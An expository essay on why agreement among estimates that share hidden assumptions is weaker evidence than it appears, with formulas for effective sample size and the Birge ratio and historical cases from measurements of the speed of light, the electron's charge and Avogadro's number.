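# Agreement among estimates that share hidden assumptions

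## Why agreement counts for less when estimates depend on each other

People usually take agreement among separate estimates as a sign that the estimates are right. When three laboratories measure a quantity and get nearly the same number, people trust that number more than they would trust a single laboratory's result. Part of the mathematical case for this goes back to the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) restates the theorem in its modern form. If advisers make their mistakes independently, and each is right more often than chance, the reliability of the majority verdict approaches certainty as the panel grows.

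Estimates that rest on the same assumption, input, dataset or method share a premise, and when that premise is wrong they tend to err in the same direction on the same question. Statisticians call this correlated error. Agreement between such estimates is still evidence, but it is weaker than it would be if they were independent, sometimes by a very large factor, and you can't tell how much weaker from the agreement alone.

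Two engineers want to know how much water a reservoir holds. One measures the surface on an aerial photograph and gets 2.0 square kilometres; the other walks the shoreline with a satellite receiver and gets 2.1. Both then multiply by the average depth, which they read as 15 metres from the same old survey chart. They report 30 million and 31.5 million cubic metres, a difference of 5%. But the chart is in feet, so the average depth is about 4.6 metres and the reservoir holds a little over 9 million cubic metres. Both estimates are too high by a factor of more than three. Their agreement supports the figure for the area, which the engineers measured in two quite different ways, but not the figure for the depth, which both took from the same chart.

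### How estimates come to depend on each other

The engineers shared data, which is probably the most common source of dependence. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu quote Morris, who wrote that most experts in a field have access to the same information and are "basing their opinions on roughly the same body of data". Estimates can be dependent even when the datasets differ. The two psychologists built a model in which each expert's opinion is a weighted average of several cues (such as a medical test or last year's share price) plus random noise. The correlation among the cues stood out as a factor in how closely experts agree. If two doctors each rely on one test, but not the same one, and neither adds any noise, they will agree exactly as closely as the two tests do.

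A shared premise is harder to spot, because it may not appear in anyone's table of inputs. Suppose the engineers use different charts, both correctly labelled in metres but drawn before decades of silt settled on the reservoir bed. Each engineer now assumes that the depth has not changed. Neither writes this down, and a reader who compares their sources will find no overlap.

Estimates made with the same method can share an error even when their data are collected separately. If both engineers measure the depth themselves, on different days, with echo sounders left on the setting for sea water, their readings will show the usual random variation but will all be off by about the same percentage. Professional training can spread a shared error across a whole field by teaching everyone the same statistical procedures.

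Copying is a cruder form of dependence, in which the second engineer hears the first one's figure and moves toward it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a 2026 paper on pooling the answers of AI models, cites the standard experimental result, from Lorenz and colleagues in 2011, that social influence makes people's estimates converge without making them more accurate. Unlike common data, copying also spreads mistakes that only the first engineer made.

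Even careful people who never copy a number can adjust their work until the results match. Suppose the second engineer did notice that the depths were in feet, and got 9.6 million cubic metres. She sees her colleague's 30 million and rechecks her work. She finds no error, checks again, starts to doubt the chart's legend, and eventually persuades herself that the depths are in metres. If she had got 31 million at first, she would have stopped there. Each check may be reasonable on its own, but she looks for errors when the result looks odd and stops when it looks right, so the errors that remain are mostly those that favour agreement.

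### What an average of dependent estimates is worth

The usual reason for collecting several estimates is to average them, and the cost of dependence is easiest to see there. Write each of n estimates as

estimate = truth + shared error + own error

where the shared error is the same number in every estimate and the own errors are unrelated to it and to each other. Let the estimates be equally accurate, each with a typical error (a standard deviation) of s, and let the errors of any two have correlation r. The shared error then accounts for a fraction r of the variance s², and the own error for the remaining fraction, 1 − r. In any single case the shared error is just one unknown number, of course. Its variance describes how large such a number tends to be.

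Now average. The own errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average is (1 − r)s²/n. The shared error sits in every estimate at full strength, so it sits in the average at full strength too, and contributes rs². Adding the two gives

variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If r is zero, this is the standard s²/n, which shrinks toward zero as estimates accumulate. If r is above zero, the term rs² remains no matter how many estimates are added. It is a systematic error, meaning one that does not shrink when the same kind of estimate is repeated or averaged.

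The effective number of estimates expresses the same thing as a count: how many independent estimates would be as informative as the dependent ones in hand. A set of m independent estimates would have a variance of s²/m. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which rises with n but never passes 1/r. The idea is older than the literature on forecasting. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* traces it to Kish's "design effect" of 1965, from the theory of survey sampling, where the worry was that people drawn from the same cluster resemble one another, so that a thousand of them tell a pollster less than a thousand strangers would.

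Five estimates of something very uncertain, with s equal to one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) and r equal to 0.6, have an effective number of 5/3.4, or 1.47. The standard error of their average, which is the square root of its variance, is 0.82 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.45 if the estimates were independent. The average is therefore typically within a factor of 6.7 of the truth, rather than a factor of 2.8. More estimates of the same kind barely help, since a hundred of them have an effective number of 1.66 and the ceiling is 1.67.

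Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied decision makers who consult several experts. They assumed that the experts' errors follow a joint normal distribution and proved that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They also derived upper bounds on the precision that dependent sources can reach, and noted that these bounds "tend to be remarkably low". They also considered how much a decision maker should pay for the experts' information. If a tenth expert adds almost nothing, consulting that expert is worth little money, and even an unlimited number of dependent experts can be worth considerably less than knowing the answer.

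In a companion study the following year, *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) compared four leading econometric models' forecasts of American output growth with the actual figures from 1971 to 1982. All 48 values of r they could compute, each the correlation between two models' errors, lay between 0.82 and 0.96. At those values, the formula makes four models worth between 1.03 and 1.16 independent ones. The plain average of the four was therefore only about as accurate as the better single models.

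Individual economists do somewhat better than that. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) used the U.S. Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll that has run since 1968 and now has about 40 participants. They drew random groups of one to twenty forecasters, 30,000 times for each size, and recorded how the squared error of the group's average fell as the group grew. It levelled off at roughly 80% of a lone forecaster's squared error for growth and roughly 60% for inflation. These fractions correspond to r in the formula, so the ceilings on the effective number are about 1.25 and 1.7. Diebold, Mora and Shin link the difference to forecasting methods. Very simple models of short-term growth are hard to beat, so growth forecasts cluster, whereas inflation has driven forecasters to a wider range of models.

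They also found that five to ten forecasters capture most of the benefit, and the formula shows why this range recurs. Averaging n estimates gives a fraction 1 − 1/n of the maximum improvement possible from averaging, whatever r is. Five estimates give 80% of it and ten give 90%.

The formula assumes that all estimates are equally accurate and equally correlated. Real estimates are not, but for simple averages this matters less than one would expect. Diebold and colleagues show that, averaged over all possible groups of a given size, the curve for unequal forecasters is identical to the curve for equal ones with suitably chosen values. The curve depends only on the average variance and average covariance of the errors, which need not be normally distributed.

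High correlation among sources is a reason to widen the range around their average, but it is a poor basis for giving each source its own optimal weight unless the record is long. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explained geometrically why one more correlated expert usually adds "very little". They also showed that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives bizarre results when the errors are nearly identical. In one quarter of the output forecasts, the four models predicted growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, and the true figure was 6.8%. Weights computed from correlations measured over only five past quarters ranged from −2.4 to 3.4 and produced a combined forecast of −9.0%. Equal weights would have given a reasonable forecast.

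Even low correlations reduce the effective number of independent estimates, though less than high correlations do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors of ten language models that judged other models' answers and found a mean correlation of 0.206. Those ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and a larger set of sixteen was worth about 4.7.

In the formula, r is the correlation between the estimates' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between the estimates themselves. Good forecasters agree partly because they all track the truth. Broomell and Budescu report that when thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in each of several years, their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. An unknown part of that correlation came from the forecasters'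 skill.

The other misreading is to treat a low r as good in itself. In the example of five estimates with r = 0.6, if the variance of each estimator's own errors rises from 0.4 to 1.4 while the shared error stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.3 and the effective number rises from 1.47 to 2.27. But the variance of the average also rises, from 0.68 to 0.88. The effective number counts independent estimates of the same quality as those in the group, and these are now worse. The absolute size of the shared error limits how accurate the average of a large group can be. *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, a paper on how to compose a panel from different types of forecaster, reaches a similar result. It recommends a majority of the most accurate type when the panel is small, and of the type whose members' errors move together least when it is large.

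### Why the scatter gives no warning

How close five estimates are to each other gives no information about the error they share. Subtracting one estimate from another cancels both the truth and the shared error, leaving only the difference between the two estimates' own errors. Every measure of scatter, including the range, the standard deviation and tests for outliers, depends only on such differences. The five estimates would therefore lie in the same pattern whether their shared error were zero or a factor of a thousand.

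An analyst who calculates a standard error from the scatter underestimates the error by more than one who merely assumes independence. In the example, the true typical error of each estimate is one order of magnitude, but the estimates typically differ from their average by only about 0.63 orders of magnitude. Dividing by the square root of five gives an apparent standard error of 0.28, while the real one is 0.82, almost three times as large. The analyst therefore believes the average is accurate to within a factor of about two, when the actual factor is nearly seven.

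Estimates cluster tightly when the methods are accurate and every kind of error is small. They can also cluster tightly when each method's own error is small but the error they share is of any size. Telling these cases apart requires something from outside the cluster, such as the true value once it is known, or an estimate that doesn't rely on the suspect assumption. Checking the estimates for internal contradictions can't reliably replace this outside evidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which studies attempts to tell from the inner workings of several AI models whether a statement is true, reports that shared errors leave no contradiction to find if they are consistent with each other.

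### When every method says yes

Much evidence comes as a verdict instead of a number, and dependence affects verdicts differently. Suppose each of several methods for testing a hypothesis returns "yes" with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. A single "yes" is then nine times as probable if the hypothesis is true, so it should multiply the odds of the hypothesis by nine. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. If the methods err independently, their ratios multiply, so two "yes" verdicts give 81, three give 729 and ten give about 3.5 billion.

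Now let all the methods rest on one premise, which has a probability of 0.2 of being false, and let every method return "yes" in that case regardless of the truth. Unanimous agreement among n methods can come about through the failed premise or through n sound verdicts, so its likelihood ratio is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1ⁿ)

The last column of the table gives the probability that the premise has failed, given all the verdicts and even starting odds on the hypothesis.

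| Methods, all answering "yes" | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with the shared premise | Probability that the premise has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 81 | 4.1 | 38% |
| 3 | 729 | 3.9 | 41% |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 2.4 | 59% |

The ratio peaks at two methods and then declines. Someone who began at even odds should be about 80% confident when two methods agree, and about 71% confident when ten do.

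The ratio can never exceed 5, however many methods join in, because the top of the fraction never exceeds 1 and the bottom never drops below 0.2. If the hypothesis is false, two sound methods will both return "yes" only once in a hundred times, so by then nearly all the false unanimity comes from the failed premise, and adding methods can't reduce that. The ratio declines because sound methods are less likely to be unanimous as more are added. Ten that are each right nine times in ten will all return "yes" on a true hypothesis only 35% of the time, whereas a failed premise produces ten "yes" verdicts every time, so a long run of agreement starts to suggest a failed premise more than a working one.

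*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect with several worked cases. In the simplest, an imaginary clay pot dug up in Britain was made in either Roman Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element identifies the right origin 70% of the time, with a positive result pointing to Britain. But one pot in a hundred comes from a manufacturer who added the element deliberately, and such a pot tests positive 90% of the time wherever it was made. If every test comes back positive, confidence in a British origin rises to about 95% at the fifth test, then falls back toward 50%. After twenty positive tests, it is about 62%.

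Gunn and colleagues' second case is the police line-up. Based on published experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out from the others, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time. Under these assumptions, if guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues see an old precedent in the Talmudic rule that the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. The parallel is suggestive but inexact because judges talk to each other,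 as Gunn and colleagues acknowledge.

The decline occurs only if a failed premise produces unanimity more reliably than the truth does. In the original example, a failed premise always yields "yes". If it instead yielded "yes" 90% of the time, as sound methods do on a true hypothesis, the decline would disappear, and the likelihood ratio would climb to 5 and stay there. A dissenting verdict would also count for much less. In the original example, nine "yes" verdicts and one "no" have a likelihood ratio of 43 million, because a single "no" proves that the premise held. In the altered example, the same ten verdicts have a ratio of 5. Gunn and colleagues note that if most of the doctored pots are British, confidence settles at the British share of them instead of at 50%, and that if the test keeps a little of its power on doctored pots, confidence falls and later recovers.

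The ceiling is much more robust than the decline, and for most purposes it matters more. The last example in *Too good to be true* has a ceiling and no decline. Cryptographic software often needs to know whether a very large number is prime. A standard test, the Rabin–Miller test, always passes a prime and wrongly passes a non-prime at most one time in four. After 64 repetitions, the chance of a wrong pass should be no more than 1 in 2¹²⁸. But all 64 repetitions run on the same computer, and Gunn and colleagues estimate that within a month a stray memory error has about a 2.6 in 10¹³ chance of flipping the one bit that would make the program pass everything. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk predicted by the mathematics alone. Beyond a couple of dozen repetitions, further runs barely reduce the risk of a wrong pass, and reducing it substantially requires more reliable memory.

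For the ten methods, too, checking the premise helps far more than seeking more agreement. Cutting the chance of a failed premise from 20% to 1% raises the best attainable ratio from 4.1 to about 67, while adding methods to the original set lowers it. Yet someone who sees only the verdicts has little to prompt a check because, as Sasahara and colleagues point out, a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong, and correlated errors can make unanimous mistakes more common than independence would suggest.

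### Ranges that are too narrow to begin with

So far we have assumed that estimators know how accurate their own estimates are, and that problems arise when the estimates are combined. In practice, estimators are often overprecise, meaning that they state a range of uncertainty narrower than their actual errors justify. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguished overprecision from overrating one's own performance and from overrating oneself relative to others, both of which psychologists had also called overconfidence. A student can think she did badly on an exam and still be far too sure of her exact mark. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, describe overprecision as putting too much probability close to one's favoured answer and too little on values much farther away.

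The classic test asks people for numbers such as the length of the Nile, together with a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. In the experiments that Moore and Healy review, those ranges contain the answer less than half the time. Experts make the same mistake, including physicists measuring the constants of nature. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose errors are strongly correlated, are also overprecise. Researchers at Berkeley found that they reported 53% confidence in their forecasts but were correct 23% of the time (*Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology*, Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024). Overprecision varies with the task. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that professional forecasters' stated uncertainty matches their errors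 for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones.

Overprecision and correlated error can occur without each other. Five forecasters may each be well calibrated, so that their 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time over many questions, yet have correlated errors. An editor who pools their forecasts as if they were independent will then publish a range that is much too narrow. If the forecasters instead err independently but each states a range half as wide as it should be, the pooled range will also be too narrow, even if the editor combines the forecasts correctly.

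When estimators understate their own errors and the pooling also ignores dependence, the two effects multiply. In the running example (five estimates, a true typical error of one order of magnitude, a correlation of 0.6), suppose each estimator claims a typical error of only half an order of magnitude. Pooling these claims as independent gives a standard error of 0.22 orders of magnitude, when the real one is 0.82. The published 90% range then extends a factor of 2.3 either side of the average, instead of the correct factor of 23, and contains the truth about 34% of the time. Correcting the individual claims while still assuming independence raises that only to 63%, and allowing for the dependence without correcting the claims raises it only to 59%. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, an early treatment of the pooling problem, concluded that the pooled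 distribution is "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence".

Detecting the two faults also takes different records. One forecaster's history is enough to detect overprecision, by counting how often the stated ranges contained the truth. Detecting correlated error requires comparing several forecasters' misses on the same questions to see whether they fell on the same side of the truth.

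## Physical constants: stated uncertainty and later corrections

Physicists have measured constants such as the speed of light and the charge of the electron for well over a century, usually stating an uncertainty. Later measurements are accurate enough to be treated as the true values, so they can be used to check whether the earlier stated ranges were wide enough and whether results that agreed with each other erred in the same direction.

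Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, made the best-known comparison of stated uncertainties with later corrections. They studied measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958 and the recommended values of fundamental constants, which reviewers compile from the best measurements of their day. They divided the difference between each old value and a much more accurate recent one by the uncertainty stated at the time. Physicists usually state a standard uncertainty, equivalent to one standard deviation. If that figure is right and errors follow the normal distribution, the difference should exceed one standard uncertainty in about a third of cases, two in about one in 20, and three in about one in 370.

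Henrion and Fischhoff concluded that physicists had been overconfident. Their chart of the speed of light, reproduced in the blog essay *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), shows shifts far larger than the error bars. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, found that measurements of a set of physical constants disagreed by more than two standard uncertainties 22% of the time and by more than three 14% of the time. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, plotted the recommended values of Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, from 1941 onward. On several occasions, such as between 1950 and 1952, the error bars of the old and new values don't overlap, and smaller jumps continue into recent decades.

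### The speed of light

In 1876 the French physicist Alfred Cornu sent light through the gaps of a spinning cogwheel to a distant mirror and back, and reported a speed of 300,400 ± 300 kilometres per second. The speed of light has been defined since 1983 as 299,792.458 kilometres per second, so Cornu's value was too high by about twice its stated uncertainty. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, explain that the ± 300 was simply the 0.1% precision he had aimed for from the start. He discussed sources of error for at least 75 pages and argued that each was small enough for his purpose, but he never added them up.

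By the 1930s, measurements of the speed of light had much smaller errors and agreed much more closely. Isaac (2022) reconstructs their history in *Escape from Zanzibar*. Albert Michelson began a new measurement in California with a rotating mirror, and after his death Pease and Pearson finished it, with almost 3,000 observations. Over the next few years, Anderson and Hüttel used a different technique, in which an electrical signal records the delay between two beams of light that have travelled different distances. Raymond Birge, a Berkeley physicist who had started the practice of reviewing all the constants together, then combined the evidence into a recommended value. The last column below gives each error divided by the uncertainty stated at the time.

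| Source of the value | Speed of light (km/s) | True value minus this one, in stated uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | 4.1 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | −0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | −1.8 |
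| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | −1.0 |

The errors in Anderson's and Hüttel's measurements are each unremarkable, since errors of that size are fairly common. The recommended value had the largest error relative to its stated uncertainty. Because several methods had converged, Birge gave it a smaller uncertainty than that of any of the four measurements above it in the table. It was off by four times that uncertainty, because combining the results had not removed the error they shared.

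The low values lasted long enough that some physicists suggested the speed of light was changing over time. Radar engineers had a more practical reason to doubt them. During the Second World War, the British guided bombers with a radar system called Oboe, which meant converting a signal's travel time into a distance. The official speed of light gave systematic discrepancies, and using 299,787.6 km/s removed most of them. Carl Aslakson met the same problem when he tried to use an American system, Shoran, for land surveying and his radar distances disagreed with those surveyed on the ground. He rechecked the equipment and the calculations, and only as a last resort calculated the speed of light from the known distances. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently analysed the same discrepancy, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s, within 0.1 km/s of his figure. A survey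 published in January 1951 recommended a speed between the older and newer values. Two other reviewers, who adjusted the constants using the data available in 1952, left out every measurement earlier than Aslakson's.

### The charge of the electron

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, e, by watching tiny charged drops of oil in air. A falling drop soon reaches a steady speed at which air resistance balances its weight. Millikan calculated the drop's radius from that speed and the viscosity of air, which is a measure of how strongly air resists motion through it. He then used an electric field to pull the drop upwards, and calculated the charge from the new speed and the radius. Viscosity enters the calculation twice, in the radius, which varies as its square root, and in the force of air resistance. The calculated charge therefore varies as the viscosity to the power 3/2,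 so a viscosity that is 0.4% too low makes the charge about 0.6% too low.

Millikan's value for the electron's charge was 0.6% too low because he used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. Henrion and Fischhoff put the error at three standard deviations. Timing more drops could not have corrected it, since he used the same incorrect viscosity to calculate the charge from every drop.

The error also spread to constants unrelated to air. For example, physicists calculated Planck's constant by multiplying the measured ratio of Planck's constant to e by Millikan's e, and they calculated the electron's mass by dividing Millikan's e by the measured ratio of e to that mass. Both results were therefore also 0.6% too low. DuMond later explained in *Pilgrims' Progress in Search of the Fundamental Constants* that two independent measurements become correlated when someone multiplies both by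 the same uncertain factor, and that the textbook rules for combining errors then give wrong answers. In 1965 he thought that surprisingly few experimental physicists knew this.

DuMond was a graduate student at Caltech, which Millikan ran, when physicists developed a second way to determine e. Physicists in America and France had used finely ruled gratings to measure the wavelengths of certain X-rays directly. When they aimed X-rays of a known wavelength at a crystal, the angles at which the rays emerged gave the spacing of its atoms, and so the volume of the crystal's smallest repeating block. Multiplying this volume by the crystal's density gave the mass of one block. Comparing that with the mass of a mole of the same material gave Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole. Chemists already knew from electrolysis how much charge a mole of electrons carries, so dividing that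 charge by Avogadro's number gave e. This method doesn't depend on the viscosity of air, and its result was almost 0.6% higher than Millikan's.

Millikan held on to his own value for a long time. He argued that X-rays sample only the surface of a crystal, where the spacing might be different. The objection was reasonable and testable, and DuMond and his colleagues ran experiments that ruled it out. Birge drew Millikan's attention to their paper, and in 1936 Millikan called DuMond to his office and conceded that the oil-drop value had to change.

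The X-ray work also relied on a shared assumption. Specialists expressed wavelengths in a unit based on the spacing of atoms in calcite, which they assumed was the same in every clear piece. Later research found that the spacing can differ by as much as 100 parts per million between samples that look clear. DuMond warned that early workers had used different crystals without knowing about this variation, so the standard tables might contain wavelengths in slightly different units. An error of that size was far too small to reconcile the X-ray results with Millikan's value, but it mattered by the 1960s, when physicists were arguing over tens of parts per million.

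### Comparing the scatter with the stated errors

Birge also gave his name to the usual test of whether a set of measurements is consistent. Kacker, Forbes and colleagues, in *Classical and Bayesian Interpretation of the Birge Test of Consistency*, call results from different laboratories consistent if they are no more dispersed than their stated variances can reasonably explain. The Birge ratio expresses this as a single number. For n results x₁ to xₙ with stated uncertainties u₁ to uₙ, and an average in which more precise results get more weight,

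Birge ratio = √( [sum of (xᵢ − average)² / uᵢ²] / (n − 1) )

If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are independent, the ratio should be close to 1. A ratio well above 1 means the results differ by more than would be expected from their stated uncertainties.

Suppose four laboratories measure a length that is really 100 millimetres, and each states an uncertainty of 2.

| What went wrong | The four results | Average | Birge ratio |
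|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the stated errors | 98, 99, 101, 102 | 100 | 0.9 |
| The first laboratory reads 4 too low and the last reads 4 too high | 94, 99, 101, 106 | 100 | 2.5 |
| All four use a gauge that reads 10 too high | 108, 109, 111, 112 | 110 | 0.9 |

The test indicates a problem in the second case, although the average happens to be right. In the third case, the average is wrong by five times the stated uncertainty, but the ratio is the same as when nothing was wrong. A common remedy for a high ratio is to multiply the stated uncertainties by it, which would widen the range in the second case and leave it unchanged in the third.

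The four light-speed measurements of 1935 to 1941 have a Birge ratio of about 0.2. If their errors had been independent and correctly stated, they would have agreed that closely only about 1% of the time, though the agreement is a little less strange because two of the four are Anderson's. Birge noticed something similar when he looked back in 1957. Eight results, from six investigators using four methods, had agreed on average twice as well as their stated errors predicted. A very low ratio is therefore worth investigating. It can mean that people overstated their errors or that they adjusted their work towards each other's results, but the ratio alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

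### Large disagreements in 41,000 measurements

For two results, the Birge ratio reduces to their difference divided by √(u₁² + u₂²). Bailey, a physicist in Toronto, calculated this ratio for every possible pair of measurements of the same quantity, across about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took them from reviews of medical trials, from tables of nuclear and particle physics, and from exercises in which many laboratories measure the same sample. Each quantity had at least five measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. He included results that were later retracted or amended, because the original paper was the best available when it came out.

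| Field | Pairs differing by more than 2 combined uncertainties | By more than 5 | Multiple needed to cover 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

This evidence suggests that medical researchers judge their uncertainties about as well as physicists do. In every field, small disagreements are somewhat more common than they should be, and very large ones are enormously more common. A difference of ten uncertainties would be about 10¹⁶ times rarer than a difference of five under a normal distribution, but in particle physics it is only about six times rarer. Bailey found that the differences fit a Student-t distribution with two or three degrees of freedom, whose tails shrink far more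 slowly than those of a normal distribution. The usual rule that two standard uncertainties cover 95% of cases is therefore badly wrong for differences between real measurements, and multiplying tiny normal probabilities together can give an answer that is wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Even these figures understate the errors in the measurements, because subtracting one result from another removes any error they share. Bailey's method would therefore have rated the light-speed measurements of the late 1930s as unusually good.

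### Overconfidence in individual judgement

Physicists calculate part of their uncertainty from the spread of repeated readings. They judge the rest, which covers possible systematic errors, and psychologists have found that people make such judgements badly. Fischhoff had studied this problem for years before he turned to physics. In 1977 he, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported that people were too often wrong about general-knowledge answers they felt certain of, and were willing to bet money on those answers.

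In the largest study of professionals, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 assessments from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges. The officials came from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident, and 96% of the individuals would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys did about as well.

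Friedman also found that two minutes of training within the surveys significantly reduced the overconfidence. That is encouraging, though quick survey answers are probably easier to improve than considered professional opinions. Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition, and careful analysis can produce different results. In an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts, Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident.

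### Why the physicists were wrong together

Psychological overprecision fits some of the history well. The rotating-mirror observations published in 1935 had a sharp central peak and long tails. Birge separated them into "good" and "bad" observations and derived the ± 6 from the good ones alone. Isaac notes that the full set gives ± 13.3, which would put the true speed within one and a half uncertainties of the estimate. But overprecision does not explain why the measurements were all 16 to 21 km/s too low.

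Unknown systematic error can bias a result, and it is clearly the main reason for the bias in Millikan's case. Sometimes nobody could reasonably have foreseen the cause. For the first five years of LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, no one realised that current leaking from electric railway lines was flowing through the machine's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnets, affecting the measured mass of the Z boson. Training in calibration might have persuaded the physicists to state a wider range, but it would not have helped them find the cause. Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, thought that calculated errors had as little to do with the real ones as "the neatness of the laboratory", because two laboratories' results almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors.

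For the speed of light this explanation is incomplete. Different methods have different weaknesses, and Birge thought it hardly credible that their systematic errors should all have the same direction and about the same size. He concluded that the investigators had produced the agreement themselves. In his account, a precise experiment gives many wildly wrong answers at first, so the experimenter hunts for faults until the result is close to the accepted value, and "Then he stops!" The engineer who rechecked her figures until they matched her colleague's did the same thing. Isaac adds that Birge had helped to set the accepted value by suggesting 299,776 ± 4 as early as 1934, partly on the basis of preliminary data from the rotating mirror.

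Bailey's comparisons between laboratories help separate these explanations. The laboratories did not know the expected answer or each other's results, so they could not stop when they reached an accepted value. They still disagreed by more than five combined uncertainties 12% of the time, so stopping early can't be the general reason why stated errors are too small. They also disagreed far more often than nuclear and particle physicists, who usually have an expected value in mind. Birge's account would predict this gap, although some of it must come from differences in skill and in the difficulty of the task. National laboratories that compared important measurement standards, where one would expect the best work, disagreed by that much 6.2% of the time, still well above the 2.4% in particle physics.

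Stopping the search for faults early can only preserve an existing error, so it can explain why Anderson and Hüttel landed near the 1935 value but not why that value was low. All three causes probably affected the speed of light measurements: a celebrated experiment had an undetected fault, its error bar was too narrow and so made the result look authoritative, and later experimenters stopped looking for faults when they came near that result. Other cases are harder to explain. Before 1973, six measurements of a quantity that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and Henrion and Fischhoff knew of nothing in the experimental procedures that explained the difference.

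Physicists can now guard against stopping early by hiding the answer from the people analysing the data. In a measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, that Fermilab published in 2021, an outsider shifted the rate of the clock that timed the data by a small secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with a further secret shift. The collaboration removed the groups' shifts only when every group had finalised its result, and the clock's shift only after deciding to publish. The analysts could not steer towards an accepted value because they did not know how far away it was. This precaution would not have prevented Millikan's error, because he would have put the wrong viscosity into his formula whether or not he could see the answer.

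## Avogadro's number: agreement that deserved belief

The X-ray method that corrected Millikan's value used Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole. A generation earlier, physicists knew this number only roughly (a mole of hydrogen gas is about two grams), and some doubted that the particles existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin did more than anyone to end that doubt. Between 1908 and 1913 he showed that very different phenomena lead to nearly the same value for Avogadro's number.

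Until then the usual estimates came from gases. Physicists used a gas's viscosity to calculate how far a molecule travels between collisions, and from that distance the molecule's diameter and the number of molecules in a mole. In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), Perrin recalled that the answers ran from 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²², depending on the gas. The calculation assumed that a gas consists of molecules and treated them as spheres. Perrin thought that people would be convinced only if "entirely different paths" led to the same values. The values below are in units of 10²², so the modern figure is 60.2.

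### Three ways to count molecules

Microscopic grains suspended in water never stop jiggling, a phenomenon called Brownian motion. If water molecules cause this by striking the grains, Perrin reasoned, the grains should behave like enormous molecules. Air thins with altitude because weight pulls its molecules down while their motion keeps them spread out, and its density halves in five or six kilometres. Perrin's grains of gamboge, a tree resin, were vastly heavier than air molecules and thinned out within a few hundredths of a millimetre. He counted them through a microscope at different heights. If there are n₁ grains at one level and n₂ at a level higher by h, then

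Avogadro's number = RT ln(n₁/n₂) / (wh)

where w is the weight of a grain minus its buoyancy, T is the absolute temperature and R is the constant in the gas laws. He could measure everything on the right-hand side.

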